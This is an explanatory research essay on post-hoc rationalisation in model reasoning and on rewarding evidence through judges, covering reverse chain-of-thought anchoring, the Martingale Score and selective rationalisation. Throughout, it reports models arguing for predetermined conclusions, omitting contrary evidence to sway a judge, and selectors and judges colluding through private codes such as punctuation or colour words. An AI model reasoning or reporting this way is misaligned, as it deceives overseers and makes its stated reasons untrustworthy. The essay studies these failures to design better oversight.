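The method's weakness is that it checks only the final answer of each trace. A random guess is right 20% of the time on a five-option question, so bad reasoning can easily pass. The check is weaker still when the answer is in the prompt, because the model only has to repeat it. Zelikman and colleagues found some traces that contained discussion of the topic but no argument for the answer, and others that contained only an assertion that the question implied it. They warned that yes/no questions would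 produce many poor traces and described filtering these out as an open problem.

They also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations by how well they justified the answer. The workers tended to prefer the traces the model wrote after training to those it wrote before, and their preference for the trained model's traces over explanations written by people was even stronger. These rankings measure how plausible the explanations seem to readers, but don't show whether they faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

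### Measuring the influence of the answer

Developers who use this method today often train a student model on traces that another model wrote. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* argues that this creates a mismatch. The writing model sees the question x and the answer y, so it samples its traces z from p(z | x, y), but the student will see only the question and must sample from p(z | x). A model that knows the answer can write a trace that leads straight to it, and a student that copies this style may not learn to explore when it doesn't know the answer.

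The researchers measured the answer's influence in three ways. One, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that reappear in the trace, excluding words already in the question and giving rare words more weight. It detects copying, but a model can avoid those words and still argue towards the answer.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the trace as the model writes it. Let H be the entropy of the probabilities for the next token, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and let z_<t be the trace before token t. For a trace of T tokens,

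trajectory anchoring = (1/T) · Σ_t [H(next token | x, z_<t) − H(next token | x, y, z_<t)]

The score is high if seeing the answer makes the model much more certain of what comes next. The researchers measured this at five points in each trace to save computation.

Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the trace helps to predict the answer. If ℓ(y | ·) is the average log-probability per token of the answer, then

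probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)]

with any value below 0 counted as 0. A score of 0.05 means that the trace removes 5% of the model's surprise at the answer.

The researchers treat a high score as a sign that the trace encodes the answer, though they accept that valid reasoning should also make its answer easier to predict. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a leaked answer from a good argument. An evidence-only judge would reward much the same quality as sufficiency.

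### Telling the model to ignore the answer

One possible remedy is to tell the writing model not to use the answer. The researchers compared a plain request for reasoning with one that forbade the model to state or hint at the answer, and with a harsher version that threatened severe punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". They also tried their own method, structural skeleton-guided reasoning, in which the model first outlines steps such as planning, inference and checking. Each step describes an operation without its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full trace from the outline, but it can see the answer at both stages.

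They applied these methods to questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, with long answers written by Qwen3-Max. In the table, 0 is the average for traces written without seeing the answer, and higher scores mean more influence. The first three columns of scores come from Qwen3-4B, and the last repeats the trajectory measurement with Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Trajectory (Qwen3-8B) |
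|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 49.6 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 50.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the number of words it copied but strengthened the answer's influence on the writing. The researchers compare this to being told not to think of a white bear, and hypothesise that the model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. They have not looked for such tracking inside the network.

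The evidence that the instruction backfires is weaker than the evidence that it fails to help. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only about one point. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar increase on a different measure, but that increase did not hold up when the researchers recalculated the scores against traces written without the answer. They dropped the measure, partly because it was sensitive to trace length and format.

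Outlining first lowered all the scores on both models, but the scale makes some of the improvements look larger than they are. In the original units, the traces reduced surprise at the answer by 5.8% after a plain request and 4.6% after an outline. Only 55% of traces scored low on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring after an outline, up from 38%. The outline prompt was also much longer than the others and told the model to build its argument through criteria and checks instead of restating the answer, so some of the benefit may come from those instructions rather than the outline.

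### What students learn from these traces

The researchers then trained students on 100,000 traces from each method. They also tested a stronger version of the outline method, in which they first trained a large model to write outlines and traces, and trained the students on its output. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard tests open-ended questions, MultiChallenge tests long conversations, and AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

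| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | not reported | not reported | 70.0 |
| Plain request | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Told to hide it, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Instructions to hide the answer helped a little on open-ended questions and hurt in long conversations. The outline methods did better on every test, but the stronger version used training examples built from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, so some of its lead may come from a better source of reasoning.

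The AIME score fell from 70.0 to 33.3, and *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* attributes much of the drop to habits learned from backward reasoning. But the training questions also contained little mathematics as hard as AIME's, and the paper gives no AIME score for a student trained on ordinary forward reasoning. The researchers did make that comparison on ArenaHard with a smaller training set. Training on forward traces gave a score only 1.2 points higher than training on plain backward traces (45.2 against 44.0).

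The researchers also had two models judge whether 500 traces could stand on their own. The judges saw the question and the trace but not the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the plain backward traces an average of 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-5.4 gave them 3.6. Both judges rated the outline methods higher, but Claude's score shows that a trace written backward from a known answer can still look largely self-contained to a judge.

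### A fixed conclusion and a free text

These forms of training all fix the conclusion and let the model write any reasoning that leads to it. In the experiments on harmful requests, choices and loans, the reward determined the conclusion. In backward generation, the developer put it in the prompt. Neither an outcome reward nor STaR's filter checks whether the same reasoning would support a different conclusion equally well. The Canadian and American loan applicants had the same finances, yet the model used those finances to argue for approval in one case and rejection in the other.

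## What a judge that sees only the evidence rewards

The loan model could defend either decision because it chose which facts to stress. *The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007), an essay on human reasoning, describes a similar problem. There are two sealed boxes, A and B, and one contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, suggest that a box contains the diamond, but none is conclusive. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

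Yudkowsky claims that nothing the arguer writes above the bottom line can change how likely that line is to be true. In some fixed proportion of the cases where an arguer has written "box B", the diamond is in box A, however good the arguments are. The conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid more. A curious inquirer, by contrast, lists all the signs on both boxes and then works out a probability, say 85% for B. Different signs would have led to a different number, so the number is evidence about which box holds the diamond.

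This claim is about the arguer's conclusion. The signs on the sheet are still evidence, as Yudkowsky writes of a blue stamp on box B in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), even when a biased speaker points them out. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) objects that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim, so the arguer's success is weak evidence that the conclusion is true. A worked example shows that the two views are compatible.

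### Ten signs on two boxes

Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, and ten independent signs each point to one box or the other. Each sign is twice as likely to point to the right box as to the wrong one. By Bayes' rule, every sign for A doubles the odds on A, and every sign for B halves them. If seven signs point to A and three to B, the odds on A are

2⁷ / 2³ = 16 to 1

which is a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. An arguer who shows a judge only the three signs for B produces odds of 8 to 1 on B, or 0.89, if the judge assumes that there are no others. If the arguer asserts B without evidence, a judge who cannot see the assertion stays at 0.5.

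Trainers could turn the judge's probability into a reward in two ways. Reward by agreement is the probability that the judge gives to the reasoner's own conclusion. Reward by truth compares the judge's probability with where the diamond actually is. One measure for this is the Brier score,

(q − o)²

where q is the judge's probability for A, and o is 1 if the diamond is in A and 0 if it is in B. Lower scores are better. The last column of the table gives the average score if the diamond is in A 16 times out of 17, as the ten signs together imply.

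| Reasoner's conclusion | Signs shown to the judge | Judge's probability for A | Reward by agreement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.055 |
| A | The seven for A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.058 |
| A | Any four of those for A | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.055 |
| A or B | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| B | The three for B | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.744 |
| B | All ten | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.055 |

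Under reward by agreement, hiding the conclusion from the judge helps somewhat. A bare assertion earns only 0.5, but it might have earned more from a judge who could read the conclusion and believed it. A also earns more than B, so a reasoner with no other incentive would learn to choose A.

But a reasoner can still raise its reward by leaving out contrary evidence. For a reasoner committed to B, omitting the seven signs against it raises the reward from 0.06 to 0.89. A reasoner that concludes A also gains by omitting the three signs against it. The best case for B earns only about 0.1 less than the best case for A, so a small extra reward for concluding B, like the preferences that Howe and Carroll trained into their model, would be enough to give B the higher total reward.

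Some existing training rewards agreement in this way. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes models that argue for assigned answers and receive more reward as the judge becomes more confident in those answers, so the models are "essentially trained to win". One prompt in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instructs a model to write so that a verifier can "deduce the same answer as the one you provided". The model could follow that instruction equally well with a wrong answer.

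*Witness or Wager*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would reward the reasoning instead of the answer. A model would have to supply things that others can check, such as citations, code or intermediate steps, and add a probability if it had no proof. This would discourage invented evidence. But the three signs for B are all real, and a reward based only on whether evidence can be checked would not penalise the reasoner for omitting the other seven.

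### A judge that allows for the selection

The arguer's 0.89 depends on the judge taking three signs at face value. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates the mistake with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports only that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky points out that the chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

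The same calculation works for the boxes. The table gives the probability a judge should assign to B after seeing three signs for it, if the judge knows there are ten signs and how the speaker chose these three.

| How the speaker chose | Odds | Probability for B |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three signs before looking, and all three pointed to B | 8 to 1 on B | 0.89 |
| Looked at all ten and showed three at random from those for B | 1.4 to 1 on B | 0.59 |
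| Looked at all ten and showed every sign for B | 16 to 1 on A | 0.06 |

In the middle row, the speaker can succeed whenever at least three signs point to B. This happens 99.7% of the time if the diamond is in B and 70.1% of the time if it is in A, so success slightly favours B, as dkl9 argues. If the speaker cannot find three signs, the judge should put the probability of B at only about 0.01. Averaged over success and failure, the judge's probability is still 0.5. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, because the speaker's effort does not change how often the diamond is in B, though the judge can learn something from a particular success or failure.

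In the last row, the arguer gains nothing by selecting signs, because the judge treats every missing sign as evidence against B. But this judge has to know that ten signs exist, and on most open questions nobody knows how many relevant facts there are. The judge also has to know which way the arguer leans, and withholding the conclusion removes the most obvious clue. The judge can still infer it from three signs that all favour B, but a more careful arguer could include a weak sign for A.

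Language model judges may not account for missing evidence at all. In *Reasoning Court* (2025), a judge chooses between the answers of two research agents. In one case, it favoured the agent with the less complete evidence, and *Reasoning Court* acknowledges that its judge does not always account for how thorough each agent's research was.

### Rewarding the truth

The Brier score is a proper score, which means that the reasoner does best on average by bringing the judge to the probability that the full evidence supports. If that probability is p, the expected score is

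p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. Showing only the signs for B is now a very bad strategy, and showing all seven signs for A is slightly worse than showing all ten, because it makes the judge overconfident.

Even so, a one-sided account can earn the same proper score as a balanced one. Four signs for A with none for B give odds of 16 to 1, just as all ten signs do. A reasoner with a target probability could therefore choose evidence to produce it. The judge would reach the right degree of belief without being shown any of the evidence for B.

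Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, state an evidence-only reward outright and base it on truth. They train a model that can process images to describe whatever in a picture bears on a question. A second model, which they call a blind reader, sees the question and the description but never the picture, and tries to answer. The reward for a description e of a picture, given a question q with the correct answer a*, is

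R(e, q, a*) = s · h · γ

where s is 1 if the blind reader gets the answer right and 0 if not. The term h is 0 if the blind reader reports that the description gives away the answer directly, and 1 otherwise. The last term, γ, is a number up to 1 that falls when the description repeats itself.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the blind reader, whose weights stayed fixed. They favoured questions that a model could not reliably answer without the picture. They then gave this model and a comparison model the same ordinary training on worked examples. They report that the extra stage with the blind reader improved results on tests that depend heavily on visual detail.

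The reward depends on the correct answer, so a persuasive description that leads the reader to a wrong answer gets nothing. But s is either 0 or 1, unlike a proper score, so describing one sign for A would get the same reward as describing all ten if that one were enough to make the reader choose A. The reward also doesn't compare the description with the picture. A model that recognised at a glance that a clock showed three o'clock could make up a suitable position for the hands, and the description would still get the reward because the reader can't see the picture. Liu and colleagues say that the evidence should depend on the picture. Choosing questions that require the picture helps, but this ensures only that the answer comes from the picture, and the supporting details might still be a post-hoc rationalisation.

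*Deliberative Credit Assignment* instead proposes a total reward that depends only on whether the reasoner solved the task. A reviewer then reads the trace and divides that reward among the steps it thinks contributed. The argument is that a reviewer can identify useful steps more accurately in a faithful trace, so models that reason faithfully will learn faster. Nobody had tested this when the proposal appeared.

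A reader of an earlier version of *Deliberative Credit Assignment* suggested that a model might add unnecessary checks, or make mistakes on purpose so that it could catch them. The author replied, correctly, that this could not increase the total reward. But the added steps could still receive a larger share of that reward, and training would then make them more common.

### Separating the search from the conclusion

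The curious inquirer has no stake in either box. Developers can imitate this neutrality by having one model gather evidence and another draw the conclusion, provided the first model's reward does not depend on what the second concludes. If the gatherer gets more reward when the second model concludes B, it has the same incentive as the arguer. If the two models are trained together, they might also learn a code that conveys the answer without real evidence.

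*VeriCUA* (2026), which assesses AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, lets the judge direct the search. When the judge is uncertain whether an agent has completed a task, it lists the information it still needs. A second model, the probe, inspects the computer and gives the judge only the result of each check and selected observations. The probe is frozen, so training cannot make it favour a verdict. In the box example, this judge could request checks of all ten signs, although it would still depend on the probe to report them accurately.

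*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a general case for judges that can look for evidence themselves. A judge that reads only the text it receives, as an evidence-only judge does by design, cannot observe anything the text leaves out and may fall back on prior beliefs. It may then mark down a new but valid approach because it is unfamiliar.

Another option is to fix the evidence and let the reasoner write only the answer. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) does this with a question and a set of retrieved documents. A judge gives the answer one of seven labels according to how well the documents support it, and the training uses no reference answer. The reasoner cannot remove a contrary document, but it can exaggerate the support. For example, an answer might present several documents as independent confirmation when they all derive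 from one report.

Repetition matters because the odds in the box example multiply only if the signs are independent. If the arguer presents each of the three signs for B twice, and the judge mistakes the copies for new signs, the odds rise from 8:1 to 64:1. To detect this, the paper sets a maximum label for honest answers whose support all comes from one origin. A higher label means either the judge made a mistake or the reasoner has learned to pass copies off as corroboration.

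Even with complete evidence, a judge may not weigh both sides. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, they had usually already listed the evidence against those verdicts. Two judges with publicly available weights had listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A judge like this might not reach 16 to 1 even after seeing all ten signs.

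### What to withhold

Withholding different information from a judge makes different faults easier to detect. Without the conclusion, the judge has to assess the evidence independently. *EviBack* (2026), a method for training search agents, applies the same idea to the correct answer. If all eight of an agent's attempts at a question fail, a teacher model assesses the evidence first and sees the correct answer only in a second stage. A teacher that saw the answer from the start might overrate evidence that happened to point to it.

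The judge may also work without seeing the question. In *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train a model to write reasoning that is sufficient by itself to predict the text that follows. If the judge could still read the question, it might solve the problem again, which would hide the fact that the reasoning contributed nothing.

Showing the judge only what the reasoner passes on from a source, such as a picture or document, tests whether the reasoner has passed on enough. A short extract can be enough if it contains the right parts. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking 166 answers found 90.8% of the faults when given only the relevant 11% of the source, and 92.7% when given all of it. But an extract that the reasoner chooses may be relevant and still one-sided.

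The reasoner's own argument or account of its work is the last thing to withhold from the judge. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) found that the generating agent's log influenced judges of AI-generated videos, even though a log cannot establish what the finished video shows. It recommends giving the judge the frames for questions about the video and the log for questions about how the agent made it. *EVIDENT* (2026) has its judge list what is visible in an agent's screenshots before assessing the answer, and accepts the agent's thoughts as evidence only if the screen shows the same information.

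| What the judge lacks | Fault this exposes | Fault the judge may still miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A claim without supporting evidence | One-sided selection | First step of *EVIDENT* |
| Question | Reasoning that helps only a reader who can solve the problem again | Reasoning that answers a different question | Viteri and colleagues |
| Source | Evidence that leaves out something the answer needs | Invented or distorted evidence | Liu and colleagues |
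| Argument | A claim of success that nothing observable supports | A sound result from a faulty process | *Don't Read the Log* |

These restrictions can conflict. A judge can only detect that the arguer has left out seven signs if it has the source, but then it can also find the answer itself and overlook gaps in the evidence. Developers could use two judges, one with the source and one without, and require the reasoner to satisfy both.

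### When changes of belief are predictable

For many questions, trainers have no correct answer, so they can't calculate a proper score. They can still check whether a reasoner's beliefs change in a suspiciously predictable way. A judge who knows how the arguer for B selects signs starts at 0.5 and, on average, ends there. A judge who takes the signs at face value ends above 0.8 on average, and anyone who knew who had hired the arguer could have predicted the direction of that change.

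In Bayesian statistics, this is a violation of the martingale property, which requires the expected change in belief to be zero whatever the starting belief:

E[Δb | b_prior = p] = 0 for every p

Here b_prior is the belief before reasoning and Δb is the change. If someone's confidence after further reasoning will be higher, on average, than it is now, they already have grounds to raise it. A rise can still be more likely than a fall if the falls are large enough to balance the rises.

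He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to measure what they call belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to move towards what one already believes. They fit a straight line to many questions,

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

where ε is the error, and call the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. At 0, the line gives no help in predicting the change from the starting belief. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise further, or fall less, than low ones. With a score of 0.1, for example, a question that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

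The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on three tasks: forecasting real events, answering questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed in each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores per step when the models reasoned alone without special instructions. All the scores differ significantly from zero except GPT-4o's on forecasts.

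| Model | Forecasts | Reddit debates | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The researchers also tried instructing models to think critically or to defend their initial belief. Across all three conditions, 51 of the 54 scores for models reasoning alone were positive. The instruction to think critically barely helped, with an average score, including debates between two copies of a model, of 0.072, compared with 0.075 without any instruction, a difference well within the margin of error. In debates about forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

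On forecasts, models and settings with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. When a model reasoned alone, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to forecasts slightly better than guessing, and 0.04 to forecasts slightly worse. He and colleagues conclude that entrenchment reduces accuracy. But this is a correlation across models and settings, and something else might make weaker forecasters both more entrenched and less accurate. They acknowledge that they did not establish the link for paper decisions.

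The scores rely on GPT-4o's reading of the text. Its ratings correlated fairly well with those of three other models (0.75 to 0.78) and two people (0.88 and 0.72), though each person rated no more than 20 questions. Random errors are unlikely to explain the positive scores, because if GPT-4o rates the starting belief too high by chance, the measured change becomes smaller, which pushes the slope down. Style is a more serious concern, because a model that opens with "it seems likely" and ends with "therefore, yes" would appear to become more entrenched even if its confidence had not changed.

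The Martingale Score can also miss post-hoc rationalisation. If a model settles on an answer, states it with the same confidence throughout and fills the trace with supporting reasons, its belief never changes and it scores 0, the best possible score. The score can miss a bias towards one answer too. If a model's belief in B rises by 0.1 on every question, whatever it believed at first, the rise appears in the intercept, β₀, and the slope is still 0. He and colleagues suggest using the score as a training objective and checking whether the Brier score improves with it. That check would be essential, because training on the Martingale Score alone could reward a model for never changing its belief.

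## Choosing passages for a judge that sees nothing else

Years before language models routinely wrote out their reasoning, researchers trained models to supply evidence to a judge that sees nothing else. In the oldest version, selective rationalisation, the model only picks words from a text, so it cannot invent evidence. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and a judge predicts a label from those words alone.

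Their main test used reviews from a beer website, where reviewers also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. For a review that gave five stars for appearance, the selector should pick a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The networks had only the reviews and ratings, with no labels showing which words mattered.

Let z_t be 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't, y the reviewer's rating, and ŷ(z) the rating that the judge predicts from the selected words. For a single rating, training minimises the average of

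(ŷ(z) − y)² + λ₁ · Σ_t z_t + λ₂ · Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The squared error trains both networks to predict the rating accurately. λ₁ is the penalty for each selected word, and λ₂ is the penalty for each place where a selection starts or stops. Seven words in a row from the middle of a review add a penalty of 7λ₁ + 2λ₂, while seven scattered words add 7λ₁ + 14λ₂, so the selector learns to pick short phrases. The selector is rewarded when the judge's prediction is close to the true rating, so misleading the judge does not increase its reward.

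For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. An attention model, which weights words instead of selecting them, reached 80.6%. This score measures whether the selector found the right subject. A selector could score 100% by picking "color" every time, without showing why the rating was high.

A model can bypass a written reasoning trace by going back to the question, but here the judge receives only the words that the selector picks. The words left out therefore cannot contribute directly to its prediction, a guarantee that *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls "certification of exclusion". But the selector reads everything, so a word it leaves out can still affect the prediction by affecting which other words it picks.

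### A code between selector and judge

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. The selector works out the label from the full text, then picks a single comma if the label is negative and a single full stop if it is positive. The judge learns the code and predicts the label accurately. The excerpt satisfies the objective because it is as short as possible and sufficient for the judge, but it explains nothing. This collusion requires no intent, because training strengthens whatever lowers the error.

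Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, looked for such codes in Lei and colleagues' system. They used only the sentences about appearance, reduced the ratings to positive or negative, and penalised the selector for picking more than three phrases or more than 20% of the words. The selector tended to pick colours. One review described the beer's foam as "a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing", but the selector picked only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews start with the colour, so the researchers suspect that the networks were using some colour words to mean "positive" and others to mean "negative".

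The judge was right about 76.4% of held-out reviews, compared with 82.3% for a model that read all the words. With the researchers' remedy, accuracy was 80.4% and the selector picked "huge tan" and "thick lacing" instead. The drop to 76.4% would make sense if the networks had fitted a code to the training reviews that worked less well on new ones. But colour can be a real reason to dislike a beer ("washed out yellow"), and a selector that simply chose poorly would also lower accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove that there was a code.

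### A third player that reads what was left out

The remedy of Yu and colleagues relies on the fact that a code leaves the real evidence behind. They added a third network, which sees only the words the selector did not pick and tries to predict the label from them. If L_p is the judge's prediction loss and L_c is the third player's, the selector pays an extra penalty proportional to

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

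The penalty is zero only when the third player's loss exceeds the judge's by at least the margin h. A selector that sends the judge a comma and leaves "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water" in the remainder would be penalised, because the third player could easily predict from those words that the review was negative.

The researchers also tried a selector that starts from an answer. An ordinary classifier reads the full review and predicts its label, and the selector then uses that label as an extra input when choosing words. They did this to improve accuracy but expected it to make collusion easier.

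The table compares results with and without the third player. The first two columns of results come from reviews covering several aspects of a beer, where the selector picked 10% of the words and the judge predicted the verdict on appearance. The last two come from the sentences about appearance, where the selector picked about eight words. Models that read everything were right 87.6% and 87.1% of the time.

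| Selector | Judge's accuracy, full reviews | Selected words on the right subject | Judge's accuracy, appearance sentences | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original, with third player | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Given a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given a predicted label, with third player | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

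The third row shows the clearest sign of collusion. The judge did as well with about eight words as a model that read everything, and this selector would rank best of the four on the judge's accuracy alone. Yet a separate model could predict the label almost as well from the words left out. In the swamp-water review, the selector picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

The third player corrected much of this and only slightly reduced accuracy, but it didn't get all the evidence into the excerpt. The words left out still predicted the label 73.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two people who read only those words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the words the original selector had left out. Leaving out some evidence may be unavoidable, since reviewers often praise the same beer in several ways and eight words can't cover them all.

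The last row matters most for post-hoc rationalisation. This selector had a label before it chose any words, yet its choices were about as relevant as the original selector's. The judge and the third player see only the words, so the same words earn the same reward whether the selector used them to reach the label or picked them afterwards to support it. The third player can therefore force a selector to supply better evidence, but it can't force the selector to decide from that evidence. If the classifier mislabels a mixed review, the selector can pick phrases that fit the wrong label, and the judge will probably predict that label too. The judge's prediction then follows from the excerpt, even though the classifier's label didn't come from it.

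The original design has the same problem. Its selector receives no label, but Yu and colleagues point out that any selector that can guess the label accurately from the text could still use a code.

Chang and colleagues propose a different remedy that uses two competing selectors. One picks words from positive reviews to show that they are positive. The other picks words from negative reviews to make them look positive. A judge receives only the excerpt and predicts which selector it came from.

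Suppose that "thick lacing" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. The honest selector can show the phrase 40% of the time and the rival only 10% of the time, so it helps the judge tell the two selectors apart. A full stop appears in nearly every review of either kind. If the honest selector used it as a code, the rival could copy it and the judge would learn nothing. The researchers prove that the best strategy is to choose words that are more common in the matching class, but the proof treats a text as a bag of words that occur independently, which isn't true of real prose.

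### Bad evidence without a code

The selector and judge can also settle on poor evidence because they learn at the same time. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains this with a text of two sentences, the first more informative than the second. The loss is 1 if the selector always shows the first sentence and the judge has learned to read it, and 2 if both have settled on the second. Once they have settled on the second, neither can lower the loss by changing alone. If only the selector switched to the first sentence, the loss would rise to 10, because the judge has never learned to read that sentence. If only the judge adapted to the first sentence, the loss would rise to 20.

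The paper proves that this is a general feature of the objective. If the judge always adapts fully to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selector's choices, so it can have minima at several extremes, including some where the selector always picks the wrong thing. The paper proposes training with a second judge that sees every sentence, weighted by how likely the selector is to choose it. This judge keeps learning about sentences that the selector currently rarely picks. Only the judge that sees just the excerpt is used after training, so the guarantee about unselected words still holds.

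In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that a selector can create a false pattern even when the data contain none. Full stops, for example, are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. But the judge sees only the excerpts that the selector takes from the reviews. If the selector picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, a full stop in an excerpt is evidence of a positive review. The judge learns this, its accuracy rises, and training pushes the selector to pick full stops from positive reviews even more often. The researchers show one positive review from which a trained selector had picked only a full stop, though they say they chose the example because it was striking.

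To test the idea, they stopped rewarding the selector for accuracy and had it pick an essentially random 10% of each review. A judge trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy. When they gave the same fragments to a judge trained on full reviews, it was right only about 58% of the time, which suggests the fragments contained little real sentiment.

The 95% accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, so the judge may have memorised fragments of the training set, which it could do without the selector creating any pattern. The 58% may be too low, because a judge used to full reviews is likely to read fragments badly. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a judge trained on a random 10% of the words predicted the verdict on appearance with 65.7% accuracy. Still, the test establishes that high accuracy on the training excerpts is a very poor indication of whether they contain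 evidence.

On hotel reviews, too, the judge trained with the standard method was 97.5% accurate about the quality of service, but people had marked only 34.2% of the selected words as the reason. Liu, Niu and colleagues added an attacker, a network that picks words from a review to make the judge give the wrong label. If the judge has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. They then trained the judge to rate both labels equally likely whenever it sees the attacker's selection. On hotel service, this raised the share of selected words that people had marked to 46.8%, while accuracy barely changed (97.0%).

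The attacker can also pick real evidence, such as a complaint in a favourable review, which teaches the judge to treat such evidence as uninformative. The researchers calculate that the judge would still give real evidence at least 75% confidence if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. But some evidence deserves more than 75%, and the judge may learn to undervalue it.

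### Evidence that has to convince a stranger

Another way to prevent a private code is to train the judge first and then stop changing it. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, did this with reading-comprehension exams. They trained a judge to answer multiple-choice questions from full passages. They then assigned one agent to each possible answer and had it choose sentences E from the passage to maximise

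p(assigned answer | E, question, answer options)

The judge saw the question, all the options and the sentences the agent chose, but not the rest of the passage or which answer the agent was defending. The reward depended on the judge agreeing with the agent's answer, so an agent could get the same reward for a wrong answer.

Sometimes agents could convince the judge of different answers by choosing different sentences from the same text. In one dialogue about how life might change over the next 50 years, the judge had to choose what the speakers were discussing: computers in the future, people's imagination or possible changes in the future. For each option, an agent found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that answer.

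The judge was fixed, so it could not learn a code from the agents, but an agent could still find sentences that exploited its quirks. The researchers compared a search agent, which tried every sentence on the judge and kept the one that worked best, with a learned agent, a network trained to predict how the judge would react. The learned agent was less likely to find quirks specific to that judge.

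They then showed single sentences to people who had not read the passage. The table shows how often people chose the answer the agent was defending, on 100 questions from each of two exams, RACE (written passages, four options) and DREAM (dialogues, three options). Both agents used BERT, an early pretrained language model, as their judge.

| Sentence shown | RACE, right answer | RACE, wrong answer | DREAM, right answer | DREAM, wrong answer |
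|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 43.3% | 28.4% |
| Chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% | 84.9% | 33.5% |
| Chosen by a search agent | 68.4% | 28.4% | 82.5% | 34.6% |
| Chosen by a learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 77.3% | 36.3% |

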